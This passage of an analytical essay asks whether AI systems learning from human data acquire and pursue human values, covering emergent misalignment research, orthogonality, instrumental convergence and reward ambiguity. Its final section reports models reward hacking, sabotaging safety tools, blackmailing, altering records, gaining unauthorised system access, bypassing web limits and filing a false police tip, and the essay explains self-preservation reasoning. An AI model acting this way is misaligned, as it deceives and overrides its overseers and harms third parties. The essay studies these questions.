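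One commenter accepts that narrow systems may use only some of the natural concepts, but expects general-purpose systems to need nearly all of them whatever their goals. The commenter adds that the hypothesis would be refuted if capable, general systems with different goals or pressures ended up with different concepts. Language models are general enough to test this, but their agreement is weak evidence because they aren't independent enough.

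### Have recent models grasped it?

In *Dialogue* (2026), Gabriel Alfour and the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad) disagree about whether language models have found a natural abstraction of good. Dalrymple thinks they found one somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Alfour thinks neither people nor machines have found one.

Until about 2012, davidad believed that a machine superhuman at every kind of thinking would also be superhuman at morality. Between 2016 and 2023, AlphaZero and similar systems seemed to be strong evidence against this, since they were brilliant at strategy but had no morality. Now davidad thinks that strategic skill can exist without morality in principle, but that in practice the most efficient way to become skilled at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts, including the concept of good, and correct their inconsistencies.

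Davidad's evidence is mostly long experience of talking to models. Davidad says that standard tests capture the concept badly, but that someone with more than 1,000 hours of practice can judge a new model in about two hours. Davidad concedes that models still often deceive their users, and compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in the exam. Coding is a particular problem because training there has rewarded cheating. In another conversation, which Vals reports in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad considers it unlikely that scaling such models up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

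Alfour's main reason for doubt is that morality doesn't look like a subject anyone has worked out. Our moral judgements are passable in familiar situations but fail badly in unfamiliar ones, and models give contradictory answers depending on how you ask. When davidad said that abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight, Alfour objected that many people think otherwise. Alfour also distrusts evidence from long conversations with models, because people who spend hundreds of hours with anything start to see the world in its terms.

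Later in *Dialogue*, the two discuss what would settle the matter. Davidad compares morality to integration, which has a simple central idea but takes many unrelated tricks to apply, and says aliens would probably integrate much as we do. Alfour replies that we would then have whole classes of solved moral problems and an agreed definition of morality. Alfour would be impressed by reliable solutions to coordination problems, an understanding of how to bring up children well, or common knowledge of the answers to questions such as euthanasia and prison. Davidad predicts that the classic moral dilemmas will largely dissolve by 2032. If they are still as contentious then, that should count against davidad's view.

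Both sides should expect current models to talk sensibly about ethics, so Davidad needs evidence that models correct the concepts in their training text instead of repeating them. A model trained only on old text could provide that evidence if it came to reject the prejudices of its sources for reasons we would accept, but it would have to be more capable than any such model built so far.

### Emergent misalignment

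Davidad also cites odd results from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

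The models may have a single concept of good and bad, so that pushing them towards bad in one area moves them towards it everywhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) provides some of the best support for this idea. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every version became broadly misaligned. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

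The team then used a sparse autoencoder to split the network's activity into about two million features. One feature, called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Misalignment also appeared in a reasoning model that was trained only with rewards for wrong answers, without examples to copy. Because a reward conveys so little information, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something already in the model.

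Nadaf found a similar structure in a model with 14 billion parameters before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking this structure throughout the model's training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice, so it may simply have learned less. Nadaf's versions of the code experiment didn't reproduce the original contrast, since models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

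Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared mechanisms in three copies of one small model, each fine-tuned on harmful advice about one subject (medicine, finance or extreme sports). They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in all three copies. Restoring the top five to their original behaviour cut misaligned answers in the finance model from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent. But these models began as identical copies, so we should expect them to reuse the same parts.

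### One concept or several?

If all these models relied on one concept of good and bad, different kinds of bad training should push their internal activity in the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two model families. In the table, 1 means two kinds of training push in exactly the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated.

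| Model | Training sets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The directions learned from medical and financial advice match well, but the direction learned from insecure code, which was used in the original discovery, has almost nothing in common with the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made that model more misaligned. Misalignment fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content.

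The third row is the strangest. The "unpopular tastes" answers, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, are harmless, yet training on them pushes the model in nearly the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice. These datasets may share something closer to "answers that people would dislike" than to evil, or the similarity may come partly from their conversational format.

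Other results suggest that the effect is uneven. Li and colleagues found that a model's answers were more evil the closer a question was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's representations, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the misalignment as broad but varying across questions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code made all four models tested less aligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the effect in GPT-4o but notes that an earlier study found none in Qwen3-32B. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once.

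Good behaviour also generalises. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a model that would help with anything and taught it to respond well to just one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. It then behaved more safely in general, including on kinds of harm that they had filtered out of the training examples.

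This experiment also tested which version of good the models learned. It used four sets of principles, based on consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (following moral rules), virtue ethics (developing a good character) and subordination to humans. All four improved general safety, but each model adopted the outlook behind its own examples. The model trained on consequentialist examples, for instance, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones. If the models had a single concept of good and training only activated it, we would expect all four to end up with similar outlooks.

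The results fit a looser explanation better. Human writing describes many kinds of people, and some traits tend to go together in them. A character who gives harmful medical advice, for example, is rarely honest about money. A model that learns to imitate one of such a character's traits will probably imitate others too. This would explain why bad behaviour often spreads, and why several versions of good behaviour spread without merging. It would also mean that the pattern comes from human writing, so another kind of learner might not show it.

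### Why agreement needs explaining

Even if very different learners agreed about what is good, we would have to ask why. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that agreement in science and agreement in ethics call for different explanations. When scientists converge, the best explanation may be that the facts led them to the answer. Williams accepted that people might come to agree in ethics too, but he didn't think they would be guided there by the way the world is.

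Chess is a clear case of the scientific kind. AlphaZero's runs settled on similar values for the pieces because of how the pieces move, and different rules would have led to different values. When ten language models condemn cruelty, their training text is enough to explain the agreement. Reciprocity is harder to classify. Selfish agents that meet repeatedly may all learn to return favours because doing so benefits them, so facts do guide what they learn. But these are facts about what benefits the agents, and a critic can still ask whether what benefits them is right.

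The philosopher Sharon Street makes a related argument about human values. According to the summary of her 2006 paper in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), natural selection did much to shape our values, and there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths. Dale and Saad compare arguments of this kind to learning that you once took a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true (one species is native there), but you have lost your reason for holding it.

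Street concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes, so a species that evolved differently would have different attitudes and different moral facts. If she is right, an independent learner has no reason to arrive at human morality unless it starts with something like human attitudes. Some philosophers reject such arguments because they seem to undermine many of our other beliefs.

A learner with no human sources could put some pressure on Street's argument. If it arrived at our values without our evolutionary history, that would be independent evidence for them, which language models can't provide. We would still have to rule out that it had faced the same practical problems as our ancestors and found the same solutions.

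Dale and Saad point out that developers can't avoid this dispute by choosing a different target for alignment. If they align a system with human preferences, it will inherit whatever distortions evolution left in them, which on some accounts include our desire for retribution and favouritism towards our own species. If they align it with moral truth, whatever that may be, the system might accept an argument like Street's and change its values drastically. An unsound argument could do the same if the system found it convincing. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence over what the system does.

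Some people still expect sufficiently intelligent agents to reach the same morality wherever they start, a view called the convergent morality thesis. In the dialogue with Alfour, Davidad argues similarly that people who keep looking for better explanations will reach the same conclusions, though not within a human lifetime. Alfour answers that many great thinkers have searched hard and reached very different ones.

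Joel Leibo, who led the apple-gathering experiments, and colleagues reject the thesis in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). They use the term "axiom of rational convergence" for the assumption that rational agents would agree on one ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They doubt this assumption and consider it unnecessary, because people who disagree deeply can live together under norms and institutions that manage their conflicts. An AI system would then need to learn what each community considers appropriate and keep up as this changes. Nobody has ever argued under ideal conditions for as long as they liked, so past disagreement can't refute the thesis, and nobody can point to a case in which it has come true.

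## Would a learner that has the concept also pursue it?

A learner can know what people value and still pursue something else. Current AI models mostly behave acceptably, but they sometimes break rules they could explain. Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems should learn what each community considers appropriate, but a system that learned this might not act on it.

We can't tell from the board games, because people supplied the goal and the programs learned only how to reach it. If a loss had counted as +1 and a win as −1, AlphaZero would presumably have become just as good at getting checkmated.

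### The pessimistic argument

The argument that knowledge of human values isn't enough has four steps:

1. A system that predicts people well will know what they value.
2. Knowing this doesn't make the system value the same things.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay in operation, keep that goal and gain resources.
4. So unless developers give it the right goal, it will use its knowledge of people for other ends and have reason to resist correction.

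Language models already make the first step plausible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the next two their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls the second step the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence is compatible, in principle, with nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent.

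According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hope that the ability to reason about means might lead to moral insight, whereas Bostrom is closer to Hume, who thought such reasoning could serve any end. Bostrom replies that his thesis holds even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, because an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might plan superbly without ever forming those beliefs. Parfit imagined someone who cares about future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a person may be irrational but could still plan brilliantly.

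This defence depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a superintelligence is supposed to outdo people at nearly everything, which should include thinking about ethics and about its own goals. Häggström (2021), *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence couldn't lack this ability, so the dispute is about whether reflection would change its final goals. A reflecting agent needs some standard for judging a new goal, and if that standard is the goal it already has, the new one will usually look worse. People do revise their deepest aims, but Bostrom suggests this is often because we don't know precisely what those aims are. The same could be true of a neural network, which has no line of code that specifies its goal.

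An agent's environment can also favour some goals over others. Bostrom gives the example of trading partners who can inspect an agent's goals and won't deal with it unless it values keeping promises for its own sake. A selfish agent then has a reason to adopt that value, because being able to trade would serve its current goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses this dependence on environment to argue against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any goal could go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. The argument does not rule out the weak version, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment.

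The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good values, but we can't use it to predict which goals a system will get from training on human text and human feedback.

### Goals that many agents share

The third step is the instrumental convergence thesis: some means are useful for so many ends that we should expect intelligent agents to pursue them whatever their final goals are. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called these tendencies "drives" that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge, and we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though most of them do it.

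Self-preservation is the usual example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". An agent also has reason to protect its final goal from change, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it keeps pursuing it. A system that training has given slightly wrong values therefore has a reason to resist having them corrected.

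Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the thesis, showing that the best strategies for randomly chosen goals tend to move towards states with more power. For example, one door might lead to a single outcome, such as being switched off, and another to a room with three further outcomes to choose from. If the four outcomes are ranked at random, the top one is behind the second door three times out of four.

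However, training doesn't pick goals at random, and a developer who rewards a system for shutting down on request is trying to produce one of the exceptions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't say which option gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further and argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity.

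These are good objections to the claim that disaster is likely by default. But the worry about learned values requires only a weaker claim, that a system with the wrong goal would often have a reason to behave well while people are checking. Knowing what people value would help it do so. Punishing the bad behaviour people notice might not solve the problem, since *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this could teach a system to seek power more discreetly.

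### Alignment by default

Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, described in *Alignment By Default* (2020) how ordinary training might produce the right goal without any special effort. The argument has two stages.

In the first, a system learns to predict the world and forms a simple internal representation of human values along the way. Simplicity matters because a simulation of every molecule in a human body would also contain that person's values, but nobody could find them in it. Neural networks often represent something as complicated as a tree with a single direction in their internal activity, and Wentworth thinks they may do the same for values.

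In the second stage, developers train the system on feedback about what people want. The feedback is only a proxy, because raters make mistakes. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of answers and get 5 per cent of them wrong, always because the worse answer sounds more confident. A system that judges by what people value will match 950 of the labels, and one that predicts the raters' behaviour will match all 1,000. With only 20 labels, the expected difference is a single label. A system that already represents human values might therefore use that representation, because learning the raters' errors would take more effort for little gain.

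So the feedback has to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy or scarce to reveal exactly how the raters err. Wentworth concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. And if two goals fit the feedback equally well, the random seed might decide between them, as it did with the Ruy Lopez.

| What has to happen | Wentworth's estimate |
|---|---|
| Training for prediction produces a simple representation of human values | about 70% |
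| Later training makes the system pursue it, if the representation exists | 10–20% |
| The whole path works in the short term | about 10% |
| The whole path works in the long term | perhaps half that |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 7 to 14 per cent, which fits the third. Wentworth sees deception as the main danger, though it need not be deliberate. If developers try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to work, they may select systems that only seem to work. The long-term figure is lower because an aligned system would also have to help design its successors, and we would have no sure way of knowing that it was aligned.

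One critic replies that "human values" can mean two things. If the phrase means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, we couldn't recognise the concept even if we had ten examples of it. If it means whatever people use the phrase for, a system can learn it from text, and we don't need the natural abstraction hypothesis. But ordinary usage is contradictory, and the critic wouldn't want to live with an AI that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase. The critic considers 10 per cent much too high and expects any success to come from people solving the remaining problems by trial and error.

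A more favourable review sees the idea as a way to use less labelled data, since a system that has already learned about people needs fewer examples to learn what they value. It still needs some examples and an assumption about how the labels relate to values, and that assumption can be wrong. The reviewer also worries that a system might contain a part that predicts accurately for a while and then uses its influence to cause an irreversible catastrophe. Wentworth answered that such a part would lose influence whenever it sacrificed accuracy, but the reviewer pointed out that this could happen too late to prevent the catastrophe.

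Language models have strengthened the case for the first stage since 2020. But even if we raise Wentworth's estimate for that stage from 70 per cent to 100, his other estimate leaves only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success.

### Why behaviour does not settle values

Inverse reinforcement learning might avoid the problem of unreliable raters by learning from what people do. It looks for the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour, where a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. But very different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

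Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a striking case of this. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and whenever someone moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to their reward, where γ is how much a reward at the next step is worth compared with one now. The best way to behave stays exactly the same.

For example, suppose a worker can be at home or at the office, and chooses at each step whether to stay or walk to the other place. Let γ = 0.5, Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(office) = 4. The "total value" of an action is its reward plus the discounted rewards from acting as well as possible afterwards.

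| Action | First reward | Amount added | Second reward | Total value, first reward | Total value, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walk to the office | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay at the office | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Walk home | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

With either reward function, the worker does best by walking to the office and staying there, so we could never tell which is right by watching the worker. The first describes someone who likes being at the office. The second describes someone who enjoys the walk there, dislikes the office and hates the walk home even more.

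To see why this works, add up the extra amounts along any route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the first state's Φ, which the worker can no longer change. All the options at the office therefore lose 4 and keep their order. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the full proof and describes what can happen with other kinds of bonus. One such bonus rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

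The ambiguity is harmless if a machine only has to do what the worker would do, but it matters once the machine differs from the worker. With the first reward function, a more patient machine (γ = 0.9) still goes to the office and stays. With the second, it never leaves home, and if it starts at the office it walks home at once, because losing 4 once is better than losing 1 at every step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that even unlimited data can fit several reward functions, and analyses how this affects different uses of the result.

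### Mistakes or preferences?

The worker in this example plans perfectly, but real people make mistakes. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner" that turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. We observe only the behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs produce the same behaviour, including these absurd ones:

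| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Always takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Never makes a mistake |
| Always takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always does the worst thing possible |

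Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The absurd pairs are very simple by this measure, because each needs little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite, because the two differ by only two minus signs. In the opposite pair, the person wants the reverse of everything we thought and is systematically bad at getting it.

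A sensible pair has to contain much more. For instance, people will pay more for goods after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good description of someone's values has to classify this as an error and specify its size. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on informal arguments, that sensible pairs are probably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account of human wants and errors could still be the shortest way to describe human behaviour, but even then the opposite account would be almost as short.

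Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions", which we didn't learn from observation alone. A machine would need some too. In a follow-up, *“Normative assumptions” need not be complex*, Armstrong argues that these could be much simpler than the values they help to find, since they have to work only for humans and can rely on facts about how humans think.

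Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested some candidate assumptions on simulated people in a simple navigation task. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Someone who tries to do badly at all of them would also fit this assumption, so they added a second one, either that people are close to optimal or that we already know what they want in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned the person's style of planning along with the rewards. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so imprecisely that the loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

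*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that people's mistakes can even help us learn what they want, if we understand how they err. If someone always picks the better of two options, we learn only which one they prefer, but if they err more often when the options are close, their error rate also shows how strong the preference is.

Text is probably a better source of normative assumptions than any of these experiments. People often write about what they meant to do, what they regret and why a friend's decision was foolish. That may be how language models learn to distinguish preferences from mistakes as well as they do. Text gives them the concept, but the feedback stage still has to train them to act on it.

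### How current models behave

We face the same ambiguity when we infer a model's goals from its behaviour. A model that passes a safety test may share its developers' values, or it may have learned to do whatever scores well in tests. Asking the model doesn't settle which is true, since Huang and colleagues found that models' accounts of their own values only weakly matched their choices.

Some evidence suggests that training can go wrong in the way Wentworth feared. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper by Anthropic on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to achieve. The researchers trained an experimental model in real coding environments used in developing Claude. It began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools without being trained to do any of these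 things, so the goal it learned was evidently not confined to coding. One experimental model isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and Del Pinal and colleagues showed that good behaviour can also spread from narrow training.

Researchers found that leading models would take harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic has eliminated the behaviour in newer models and believes it came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, the blackmail is weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because the models may have picked up the role from human stories instead of working out that a system can't achieve much once it has been switched off.

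In 2026 Anthropic's Alignment Science blog described subtler problems that remain. Models acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. In some cases they altered records or hid a code change.

Models have also broken rules outside invented scenarios. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models kept to their assigned task and didn't pursue goals of their own. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic blamed its own security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and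 their "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later search of recent internal tests that found no model breaking out of a properly configured test environment, though models did exploit configuration mistakes.

More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier ones.

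Most of these actions look like attempts to finish a job. They fit a model that gives too much weight to completing its task and too little to the limits, as we might expect if training rewards success more reliably than restraint. They also fit a model that would keep to the limits but misjudged which ones applied, and we can't tell from the actions alone which explanation is right. The police tip is harder to excuse. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. A model that can discuss ethics at length presumably has the concept of a false statement to the police.

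Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This limits the damage a model can do while its developers work on what it pursues.
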